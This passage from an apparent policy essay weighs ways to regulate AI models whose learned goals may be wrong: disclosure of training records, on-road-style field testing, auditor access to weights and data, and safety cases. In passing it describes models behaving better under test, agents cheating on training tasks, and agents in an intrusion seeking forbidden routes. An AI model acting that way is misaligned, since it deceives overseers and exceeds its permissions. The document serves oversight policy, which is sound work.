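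An equivalent rule for AI could prohibit a system from performing its declared task worse in ordinary conditions that the test leaves out. The CoinRun agent would break this rule whenever it met a coin in the middle of a level. But the analogy with Volkswagen fails because nobody writes a learned goal. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so investigators could look for the instructions that detected a test and for the people who had approved them. A company may not know that its model has a learned goal, and the network may have no separate part that an inspector can identify as the defeat device.

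Regulators could still ban companies from deliberately training a model to recognize official tests and behave better in them, and documents or employees could provide evidence of violations. This ban would deter fraud but would do little about goals a model learns by accident.

Disclosure rules could cover more. A US manufacturer applying for certification has to list its auxiliary emission control devices and justify any that make the emission controls less effective. An AI developer can't list a model's learned goals in the same way, but it can disclose what its training rewarded, which training tasks the model cheated on, and how it retrained the model after a bad result. If OpenAI had been required to review and disclose trends in its training records, someone might have noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion that the agents were increasingly searching for forbidden routes.

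Regulators could compare these disclosures with training logs and penalize false or missing entries. The developer would have to pay to keep and review the logs, and could dispute whether a particular trend mattered. Even an honest developer would leave out anything it didn't know about. A developer could also comply by handing over so many documents that nobody noticed the important ones.

On-road testing avoids this problem because a tester can find a discrepancy without knowing its cause. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new types of car to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise.

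For AI, outside testers could sample a model's real work and compare how often it misbehaves there with how often it misbehaves in tests. A regulator could require the company to explain any large difference, but shouldn't penalize it automatically, because the difference can have an innocent cause, such as wrong guesses about a test's purpose, which Hsu and Arnesen studied. The company could contest a finding by showing that the two sets of tasks weren't comparable.

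This kind of testing costs more than road-testing a car with a gas analyzer. Testers need access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems, and somebody has to judge the outcome of long tasks. Road tests also suit cars because one high-emission trip does little damage, which isn't true of a failure by an AI system running a power grid.

Companies can also adapt to the limits of a realistic test. Some European cars reduced their emission controls outside a certain temperature range, and manufacturers said this protected the engine. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that kept one control fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. It held that the exception for engine protection couldn't justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. An AI developer could similarly describe a failure as an exceptional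 case outside the system's intended use, so regulators would need to check how often users encountered it.

### Giving auditors access to the model

An auditor who can only send questions to a model sees little more than an ordinary user does. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue for two further kinds of access. "White-box" access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity, and train it further to see what changes. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

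A model's weights and training data are both relevant to its goals. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the three successful teams had access to both, and the team that failed had access to neither. Four teams are a tiny sample, but AI auditors later depended on the same kinds of access.

Access doesn't guarantee that auditors will understand what they find, and audit detection rates remain modest on difficult models. But a rule requiring access is much easier to enforce than a rule against wrong goals, because the regulator can check whether auditors received the right model, the data they requested and enough time to use them.

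The EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires part of what a rule about goals could ask for. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where it is available. These provisions support monitoring after release, and signatories can avoid them for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. They don't require signatories to give the evaluators weights or training data.

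The Code also gives auditors two useful protections. A company can't normally delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, and it can't train its models on the auditors' test runs without permission. Repeated testing and retraining can favor models that a testing method fails to catch. The ban on training helps with this, but a company can still read the auditors' conclusions and write its own training examples.

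In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute needs companies' agreement to test their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the two companies would not let the institute test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It identifies the lack of legal powers to demand access and the lack of independent verification as separate gaps.

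Testing before release may also come too late. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned in its letter that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and that some may never go on sale. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on an internal OpenAI research model, which would not have been covered by a right of access that began only at public release.

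The British government wants this to change. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring, openness about automated research and risk management, but they will be voluntary.

Mint's *AI oversight* reports budgets that indicate the cost to governments: about £66 million a year for the UK institute and $10 million for its US equivalent. Companies also have to protect their weights and trade secrets, so auditors could work on company premises or through a restricted connection. However, the UK institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders may not learn why an auditor was worried.

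A company can contest an audit by repeating the tests on its own model, but outside scientists usually can't because they don't have the model. A second audit team with different tools would help settle disagreements. It would also make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor, allow only a few days of testing, and advertise the lack of findings as proof of safety.

### Requiring a safety case

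A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain has long required operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to prepare them. Requiring a safety case for an AI model puts the burden of proof on the AI company. If nobody knows what goal the model has, the company has to show why releasing it is acceptable anyway.

The EU Code requires something similar. Before release, a signatory has to give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. For an agent that orders supplies, the justification might no longer hold if a manager stopped checking its orders. The signatory must also describe the limitations of its safeguards, including whether training against bad behavior could make future bad behavior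 harder to detect.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe several arguments a developer could make, including that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it wouldn't try. Evidence about goals is essential only to the last argument. A developer with weak evidence about goals could still get approval by limiting the model's access and proving that the limits work.

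Imperfect audits are useful here because they can be combined with other protection. The chance of a severe failure caused by a wrong goal is at most

P(wrong goal) × P(safeguards fail | wrong goal).

Suppose a regulator will accept a chance of 1 percent. Before the audit, the chance of a wrong goal is either 5 or 50 percent, and the audit wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models. The table shows how reliable the safeguards must be after a clean audit.

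| Chance of a wrong goal before the audit | Audit's detection rate | Chance after a clean audit | Highest acceptable chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.2% | 4.4% | 23% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.6% | No limit needed |
| 50% | 22.2% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a regulator could act on evidence too weak for a pass-or-fail rule. If the starting probability is unknown, the regulator can ask for safeguards adequate even under a pessimistic assumption. A better audit would then let the company use looser safeguards, so the company would have a commercial reason to improve its audits.

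The difficult part is estimating how often the safeguards would fail. Developers can test them by having a model attack them, even without knowing the released model's goal. But a more capable model may get past a safeguard that withstood these tests. The argument would also be falsely reassuring if the company used the same mistaken assumption to estimate both probabilities.

Outside experts can challenge a safety case one step at a time. For example, they can accept that an audit was competent but deny that its results apply to week-long tasks. Checking each step takes expertise and time, so a regulator with few technical staff may have to rely on the company's account. The company could respond to a refusal by supplying better evidence or accepting tighter limits on the model's use.

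A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft had a safety case, but that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

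AI developers could make the same mistake with a model that has a long record of good behavior. A regulator can reduce this risk by appointing reviewers to look for conditions in which the safety case fails, and requiring the developer to give them all its evidence, including the unfavorable evidence.
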